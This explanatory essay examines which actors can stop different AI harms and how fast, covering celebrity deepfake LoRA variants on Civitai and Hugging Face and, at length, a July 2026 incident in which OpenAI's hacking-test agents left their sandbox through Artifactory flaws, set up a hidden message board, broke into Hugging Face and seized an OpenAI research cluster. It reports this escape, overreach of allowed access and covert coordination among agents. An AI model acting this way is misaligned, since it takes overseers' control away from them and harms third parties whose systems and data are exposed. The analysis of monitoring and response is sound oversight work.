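A layer of the model that is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers has a million parameters. In a typical adaptation, A might be 1,000 by 8 and B 8 by 1,000, so the user trains only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many. According to online guides, 20 pictures of a person, 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory are enough to adapt a model. Such a computer is far below the threshold of 16 H100 chips at which the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register.

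If Stability AI and Black Forest Labs stopped releasing models tomorrow, the copies people have already downloaded would not be affected. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model from OpenAI in July 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

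Developers still control their next release, and that can matter a good deal. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 per cent of the new LoRA variants of Flux on the site depicted identifiable people. If Black Forest Labs had kept Flux on its own servers, deepfake makers would still have had Stable Diffusion, but their number would probably have grown more slowly.

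The websites that host deepfake variants of image models are a more promising target than the companies that made the original models. About 90 per cent of the deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that the researchers identified were on Civitai, and the rest were on Hugging Face, a well-known site for sharing AI models. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity variants, and one of them uploaded 975.

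Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the sites delete variants that break their rules, ban the most active offenders and ask for proof that the person depicted has consented. Civitai had shown it could enforce a rule it cared about by blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce sexual images of children. Its policy for adults was weaker, because it banned sexual images of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban the models that make them. Stricter rules would have cut off new downloads from the main source, but could not have undone the 14.9 million earlier downloads.

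### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it took days to stop them even though they were running on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, and had tried to keep them off the internet. Many of the models were working as agents, which could act through software tools without a person approving each step. The most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to sell.

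The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note for others in Artifactory, the JFrog program that supplied software packages to the test machines. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later led the response did not understand how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

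On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the program, which closed one route to the internet and happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests with the same model and the same impossible problems, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and had found another way onto the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board took part, according to an outside analysis described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's own staff and security software detected the intrusion and shut it out. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible, or whether the attacker had used a commercial service or an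 open-weight model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Two days later an OpenAI alarm detected unusual use of login credentials, and the company began stopping the tests. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, it connected the tests with the attack. OpenAI (2026) says it then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

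Hugging Face could protect only its own servers. Meanwhile, the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters. Only OpenAI could shut them all down, because the model was running on OpenAI's equipment. If a system could copy itself to other computers, stopping the company that made it would not stop the system.

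OpenAI did not know what its models were doing in these tests, whereas a regulator could usually assume that the owner of a CFC plant knew what the plant was making. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not applied such monitoring to these tests. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and the next one may look different.

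OpenAI has also told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September, an alert came after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. This was much better than in July but may still be too slow for a serious attack, since in July one agent's method of getting files out of Hugging Face spread to hundreds of other agents within hours.

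### Damage that outlasts its source

After the agents were gone, Hugging Face rebuilt the servers they had broken into, replaced stolen credentials and advised its users to change their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China that it could run on its own computers. Open-weight models are impossible to withdraw because anyone can keep running a copy, which is also why Hugging Face could use one to investigate the attack.

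Leaks do more lasting harm when the leaked information can't be changed. A stolen password is worthless once its owner changes it, but patients can't change their medical histories. According to Rai, one of OpenAI's experimental models also accessed an Australian health system's database. If patients' records ever leaked this way, shutting down the model would not make them private again. During the July attack, some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The site could delete the dataset, but not copies people had already downloaded.

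Software flaws last until users install a fix. The agents had escaped through flaws in Artifactory that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. JFrog then issued a corrected version, and the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that its release notes credit OpenAI for eight vulnerabilities. Such announcements help customers protect themselves but also tell attackers where to look. If 10,000 organisations used the faulty version and 30 per cent of those still exposed updated each month, about 3,400 would remain exposed after three months and 1,200 after six. JFrog can urge customers to update sooner, but OpenAI can do very little to reduce this exposure, even if it stops testing altogether.

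If a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud someone of $10,000, the developer can close the criminal's account within minutes of finding out, but whether the victim recovers the money depends on how fast the bank freezes the transfer. The criminal can also continue with a downloaded model, because writing a convincing letter doesn't require the newest one.

| Type of harm | Who can stop it | How fast | What remains |
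|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in a hosted chatbot (GPT-4o) | The developer | Four days in 2025 | Decisions that users made on its advice |
| Misuse of a hosted model's skills (Fable 5) | The developer or its government | Immediately, once ordered | The same skills in other companies' models |
| Sexualised images from a hosted generator (Grok) | The developer | Eight days to the first limits on X; app and website still open later in January | Images already online |
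| Deepfakes from downloadable models | Hosting sites, for new downloads | As soon as they enforce a ban | Every copy already downloaded |
| Agents running on the developer's computers | The developer, once it notices | Nine days from break-in to identification in July 2026; under three hours in September | Compromised accounts and servers |
| Stolen passwords | Their owners | Hours or days | Anything the thief took before the change |
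| Leaked private records | Nobody, once others have copies | – | The records, permanently |
| Known software flaws | The software's maker and each of its customers | Weeks or months | Systems that nobody updates |
| Fraud | The developer, for its own model; banks and police for the rest | Minutes to close an account | Lost money, and criminals who switch models |
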